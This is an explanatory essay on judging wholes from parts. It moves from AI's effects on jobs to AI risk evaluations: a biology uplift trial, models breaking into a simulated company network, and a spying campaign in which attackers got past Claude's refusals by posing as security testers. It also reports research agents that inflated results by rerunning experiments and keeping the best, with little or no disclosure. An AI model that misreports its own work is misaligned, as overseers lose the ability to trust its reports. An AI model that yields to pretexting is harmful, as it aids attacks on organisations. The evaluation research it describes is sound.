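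Suppose a worker has ten tasks and ten hours, spends an hour on each, and does each with a quality of 1. Output is the product of the ten qualities, so it is also 1. If software takes over nine of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last one. In the simplest version of the model, quality rises in proportion to time, so that task's quality rises to 10, and so does output. If the software's quality is only 0.9, output rises to 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. The gain disappears at a quality of about 0.77, because errors in the nine automated tasks compound, as an agent's errors do over a long piece of work.

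The worker who does the last task has become more valuable, and the employer may pay more to keep them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) concludes that exposure scores overstate job losses whenever tasks depend on each other in this way, because the scores add the tasks up.

The model's weak point is its assumption that extra time keeps improving the result. A clerk who has ten hours instead of one to settle a dispute over broken chairs won't settle it ten times better. Once extra time stops helping, the hours saved again reduce the number of workers needed. A reader commenting on Imas's post noted that, under the model, people in such jobs would become more and more valuable until the last task was automated, then lose their jobs almost overnight.

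Imas focuses on jobs that consist of very few tasks. Suppose a company must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to pay someone to do them. If the task is the only one left, the company saves the whole wage, so it has a much stronger reason to invest. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, though consultants score higher on exposure. Waymo's taxis support this view, since the company automated the main part of a taxi driver's work despite the enormous cost.

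### Two kinds of clerk

A job's pay can also rise or fall depending on which of its tasks disappear. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, with inventory clerks, who kept stock records and worked out prices. Computers changed both occupations in the same decades. Both groups of clerks did a great deal of routine work that software could take over, so their exposure scores would have been similar.

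| United States, 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left mostly counting and stocking shelves. More people could do that work, so employment rose and pay fell.

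Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task's description were, which avoided judging the content of the task. They acknowledge in their earlier paper, *Expertise*, that the fall in the number of accounting clerks could have another explanation, that companies needed only so much bookkeeping however cheap it became. The growth of online shopping, which has little to do with how difficult warehouse work is, probably also created many warehouse jobs. Their explanation accounts for changes in pay better than for the size of an occupation.

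The history since 1980 gives a fairly clear precedent for the clerk whose software reads invoices. Typing in figures takes less expertise than chasing fraud or settling disputes, so Autor and Thompson's reasoning predicts fewer clerks with higher pay, but not the end of the occupation. Frey and Osborne's 98% figure suggested near-certain replacement, while Arntz and colleagues' survey suggested that most such clerks were hard to replace. About a third of the jobs disappeared over 38 years.

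### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In his original advice about training, he had not distinguished image analysis from the rest of a radiologist's job.

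Imas counts more than 870 FDA-approved AI tools for radiology. They mostly handle routine pattern recognition, while radiologists deal with difficult cases and talk to patients and other doctors. According to Autor and Thompson, radiologists also manage staff, document findings and keep up with research.

Employment can stay steady even when AI is used heavily. If reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and AI makes the reading twice as fast, each patient takes 25% less of the radiologist's time. A hospital that scans a third more patients then needs as many radiologists as before. An ageing population and faster results could well produce that increase over ten years.

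Hospitals can also change radiologists' duties. Gans imagines one hospital where radiologists also check the AI's performance, and another where a specialist does the checking and the radiologists advise other doctors. A forecast that assumes radiologists will have the same duties in 2030 as in 2016 would be wrong about both hospitals, in different ways.

One hospital group's staffing is weak evidence about a whole profession, and radiology has features that many occupations lack. Law and professional rules keep a doctor responsible for the diagnosis, and demand for scans was growing anyway. Hinton's error was large, but forecasts about translators or customer service staff may not fail in the same way. In Broady and colleagues' figures, employment of interpreters and translators fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, and of customer service staff by 7%.

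### Fewer hires without a replaced job

AI can reduce employment without automating a whole job, and assuming otherwise is as much a mistake as the 47% headline. Suppose a department of 20 people uses AI for parts of everyone's work and saves 15% of their time. If the amount of work stays the same, 17 people can do it. Two people leave in a normal year, so the company can get down to 17 by hiring nobody for a year and a half. AI has not automated anyone's whole job and the company has dismissed nobody, but three people who would have joined the department have to look elsewhere.

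*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest study of recent American payrolls, found no widespread loss of jobs. It used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

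Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would have ended with 89 and the other with 110, a gap of 19%. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The difference came from hiring, because young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs.

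Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic to group occupations by how people use AI in them. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not show the same decline where people mostly work on tasks with Claude. They suggest that AI does well at checkable work that follows written procedures, which companies have traditionally given to beginners, and less well at what people learn through years of practice.

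They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline. In their main comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. When they compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks to about 9 points and is barely distinguishable from chance. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

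After the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google attributed the decline to interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. That explanation is weaker now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Education is a more serious problem for the study. If exposure scores mostly identify mental work, as Rai argues, then something other than AI may be hurting graduates' occupations. But controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are best at the work graduates do. The payroll data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

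Other researchers have found little effect. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, and they report that Yale's Budget Lab found unremarkable changes in the mix of occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of chatbot use to official employment records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours.

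These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their previous job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. When Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring, they found that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Workers of that age also make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change for them barely affects the total.

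Amodei's remark that "everyone" does the last 10% has the same problem. It can be true of everyone already at the company even if the company hires far fewer beginners. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find signs of both in American data. Since language models became available, workers in highly exposed occupations have become less likely than others to find or switch jobs, while those who stay have more often changed what they do within the same job.

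## What happens to risk forecasts when one ability is counted as the whole threat?

Safety researchers also have to judge a whole from its parts. A company about to release a model wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and nobody can safely find out by trying. Researchers instead test abilities that such an act would require, such as answering questions about laboratory work or breaking into one deliberately weak program, as in Cybench. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks "precursors", meaning skills that come before a dangerous ability, along with simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

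Tests of the parts of an attack also give earlier warning. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tests of single hacking skills. The institute also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so treating the 73% as its chance of a successful attack would have more than doubled the rate seen in the simulation. But a model that reliably reached step 22 and never finished would score zero on a test that counted only finished attacks, and people would have little time to prepare for the next model.

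### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Language models outperform experts on several written biology tests, including some on planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this knowledge helps a beginner at a laboratory bench.

In the summer of 2025, the study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants chose which tasks to work on, though some opened only after they had completed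 others. They received no instruction in how to do the work and could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner.

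Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group than in the internet group. The models helped people start and get further, but did not measurably help more of them finish. A study that measured only these steps would have reported a fairly consistent benefit.

Hong and colleagues suggest why results on the written tests differ from results in the lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a wrong answer can often recognise it. A beginner may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply, and the models were often wrong on the task that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show careful handling.

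"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "no effect". Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. So few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So those models probably gave those beginners some help, but are unlikely to have given them a great deal.

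The trial itself tested only part of the work. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even the nine who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could do the whole project alone.

The models in the trial are also several generations old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that it was treating all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. That grade is a precaution and doesn't mean that beginners have succeeded with these models in a laboratory. The trial is good evidence that written tests exaggerated what a beginner could do with AI in 2025, but it can't show what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

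### A simulated company network

In cybersecurity, the forecasts have recently been too low. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulation with a small, weakly defended network, the AI Security Institute introduced a harder one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy has no planted way in for the models to find.

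*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
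| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models succeeded the first time the institute used the simulation. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected this until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its simulations before.

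GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had no successes in the table, and a forecaster who saw only that row could easily have concluded that this kind of attack was years away. But completion can rise suddenly once each step becomes a little more reliable. Other tests show a less abrupt change. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the average success rate on its full attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. The older model's failures may also have been partly due to the budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to the institute, the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

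The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Automated defences were running, but no security team watched the network or responded. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, although this also gave the models fewer ways in. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold. The result therefore applies more to attacks inside a network than to breaking in from outside, and it doesn't establish whether the models would escape notice. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

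The 23 successes also all come from one network, Zero Energy. They show with 95% confidence that the models' failure rate there is at most about 12%, but more runs on that network would not show how the models do on a different one. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard" and none of those graded "Elite". The institute still regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways that suggest further abilities.

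Some reports compared the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed with the five months people needed. Thesis9 points out that the people spent those months building the test network, while the model broke into it. The five hours were also the model's fastest run, about a third of its median time.

### What "80 to 90 percent" counted

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had stopped a spying operation in which its own model did most of the work. According to Anthropic, a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

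The widely repeated claim was that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic's wording was 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work", meaning the technical execution, such as mapping a target's systems, looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate in the first place by pretending to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences.

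Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace and number of requests and the patterns of activity, and it doesn't explain how it converted these into a share of the work. The share depends heavily on whether one counts time or decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did about 95% or more of the work in both. But people made all the decisions about whether to go further at the points Anthropic lists.

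The percentage may leave out some human work. People built the system that divided the attack into small requests. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Help Net Security's headline *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* widens the claim by applying the top of Anthropic's range to the whole "attack campaign". The article beneath it quotes the original phrase about tactical work.

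PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security specialists were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders and check its account. It also has a commercial interest, since its report argues that defenders need Claude. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. Ordinary scanning programs already send thousands of requests without a person, so a high share of automated activity was not new in itself.

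The complaint about evidence still holds, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the percentage. The doubt about whether models could do such work now looks less justified, because a year later two models completed Zero Energy without human help, though in a simulation.

### AI agents doing AI research

Some forecasts of extremely fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so that each generation speeds up the next. Agents are already good at parts of that work, particularly at improving a score that a program can calculate. Two studies from 2026 tested agents on larger parts of it.

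Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their improvements with that of a recently published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published method's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after a correction for how much its method slowed training. In the full report of the same name, Owen puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no useful gain.

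Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best, so that luck looked like progress. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention it. Newer models, which had probably seen the published paper during training, did better but still did not match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still difficult for the models, even when they don't have to think of it.

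In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents handled the engineering well but showed poor judgement. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing time to answer the central question of each unpublished paper. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software around the model, but they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

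The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave a 2 and a 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model. Their own automatic reviewers rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

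Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which underestimated the agents' engineering. Their median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

The reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have affected the grades they gave. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Their finding about misconduct also differs from Epoch's, since their agents abandoned attractive claims instead of inflating them. Epoch's agents probably had more opportunity to cheat because they had a score to raise.

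Neither study supports the view that AI can already run its own research, but they don't rule out a rapid acceleration of AI research either. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving numbers that a program can check.

### When a person can supply the missing step

A company that wants to replace its accounts clerk needs software that can do the whole job, including disputing a delivery of broken chairs with the supplier. If the software can't, the company still needs a person. Someone with bad intentions can do the missing step by hand, since they aren't trying to replace themselves. For misuse, the relevant measure is therefore *uplift*, how much better people do something with an AI system than without it. A model can provide a great deal of uplift without being able to finish a task alone.

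Suppose a crime has two hard steps, and a person has a 10% chance of managing each, so a 1% chance of managing both. If AI raises the chance on one step to 90%, the chance of completing the crime rises to 9%, nine times what it was, even though the AI can't commit the crime on its own. But if the person could already do that step 90% of the time, the same AI would add nothing. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the added risk depends on what the person can already do.

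The laboratory trial suggests that people can't always supply what a model lacks. Its participants had time, equipment and hands, but most of them still failed because they lacked practical skill and the models couldn't give it to them. The spies had that kind of skill. Anthropic describes them as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and a group like that could probably have broken into some of its targets without Claude. Claude mainly increased the scale of the operation by letting a few operators work on many organisations at once.

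So AI may give the most uplift to people between these extremes, who have most of the skills a harmful project needs but lack one or two. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, which fits this idea, but their own trial could not test it because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

The missing step can also come from another model. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND reports that one AI model built on progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. A developer who tests each model separately would miss this.

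Criminals can also accept far more failures than an employer can. An accounts department could not use software that settled only one invoice in ten. An attacker with a 10% chance against each of 30 companies has a 96% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent, and at $168 a run all 30 attempts cost only about $5,000. The argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, where an attempt can take weeks, uses up materials and may expose the person making it.

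Defenders can also add steps to an attack. A security team that notices an intruder can cut off the connection, but Zero Energy had no such team. RAND recommends tests with active defenders, partly because models are close to solving everything in the tests without defenders.

The contrast with employment is only partial, because an employer can also put a person where the software fails. A department of 20 can shrink to 17 without AI doing anybody's whole job, with the number of people falling roughly in line with the hours saved. In a harmful project, help with one step could be the difference between a plan that fails and one that works.

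AI research falls somewhere in between. Researchers at an AI company can supply the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, so agents that can't write a good paper may still make the company faster. But the researchers' time then limits how much faster it can get, as Amdahl's law predicts. A forecast that AI will improve itself without waiting for people assumes that AI can do the missing step, just as a forecast that AI will replace the clerk does.

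### How developers' thresholds use partial evidence

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and the highest grade is "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

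Both definitions describe complete acts, but OpenAI responds without waiting for proof that a model can perform one. Before it released its first Astra model, it wrote that early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards. Partial results are enough to trigger precautions, and the company has to find evidence against the danger before it can relax them. In July, it also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the "High" grade for cybersecurity, with safeguards to match, although the model never got through Zero Energy.

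In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. The AI Security Institute found that its results supported the rating, particularly the part about carrying out a new attack from a general goal. The match isn't exact, since Zero Energy was a simulation and the setup error gave the models a head start. This matters little for a precaution, and a real attacker may also already have a foothold or buy one.

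The phrase "without human intervention" is less suitable because it covers only the danger of a model acting alone. A model that needed a person for one step in twenty would fall outside it but could be almost as useful to a criminal. Whether OpenAI's rules cover such a model depends on how readily OpenAI uses the lower grade.

Safeguards that stop an attacker from using a model can also stop someone who is trying to protect a network. To address this, OpenAI offers approved security workers a version that refuses less often, while monitoring what they do with it.

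The evidence so far points against full automation of AI research. OpenAI reported in its July document that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the High level for self-improvement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol independently, under an agreement that gave OpenAI's lawyers and press office approval over the published account. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the results were treated. R&D World reports that METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level.
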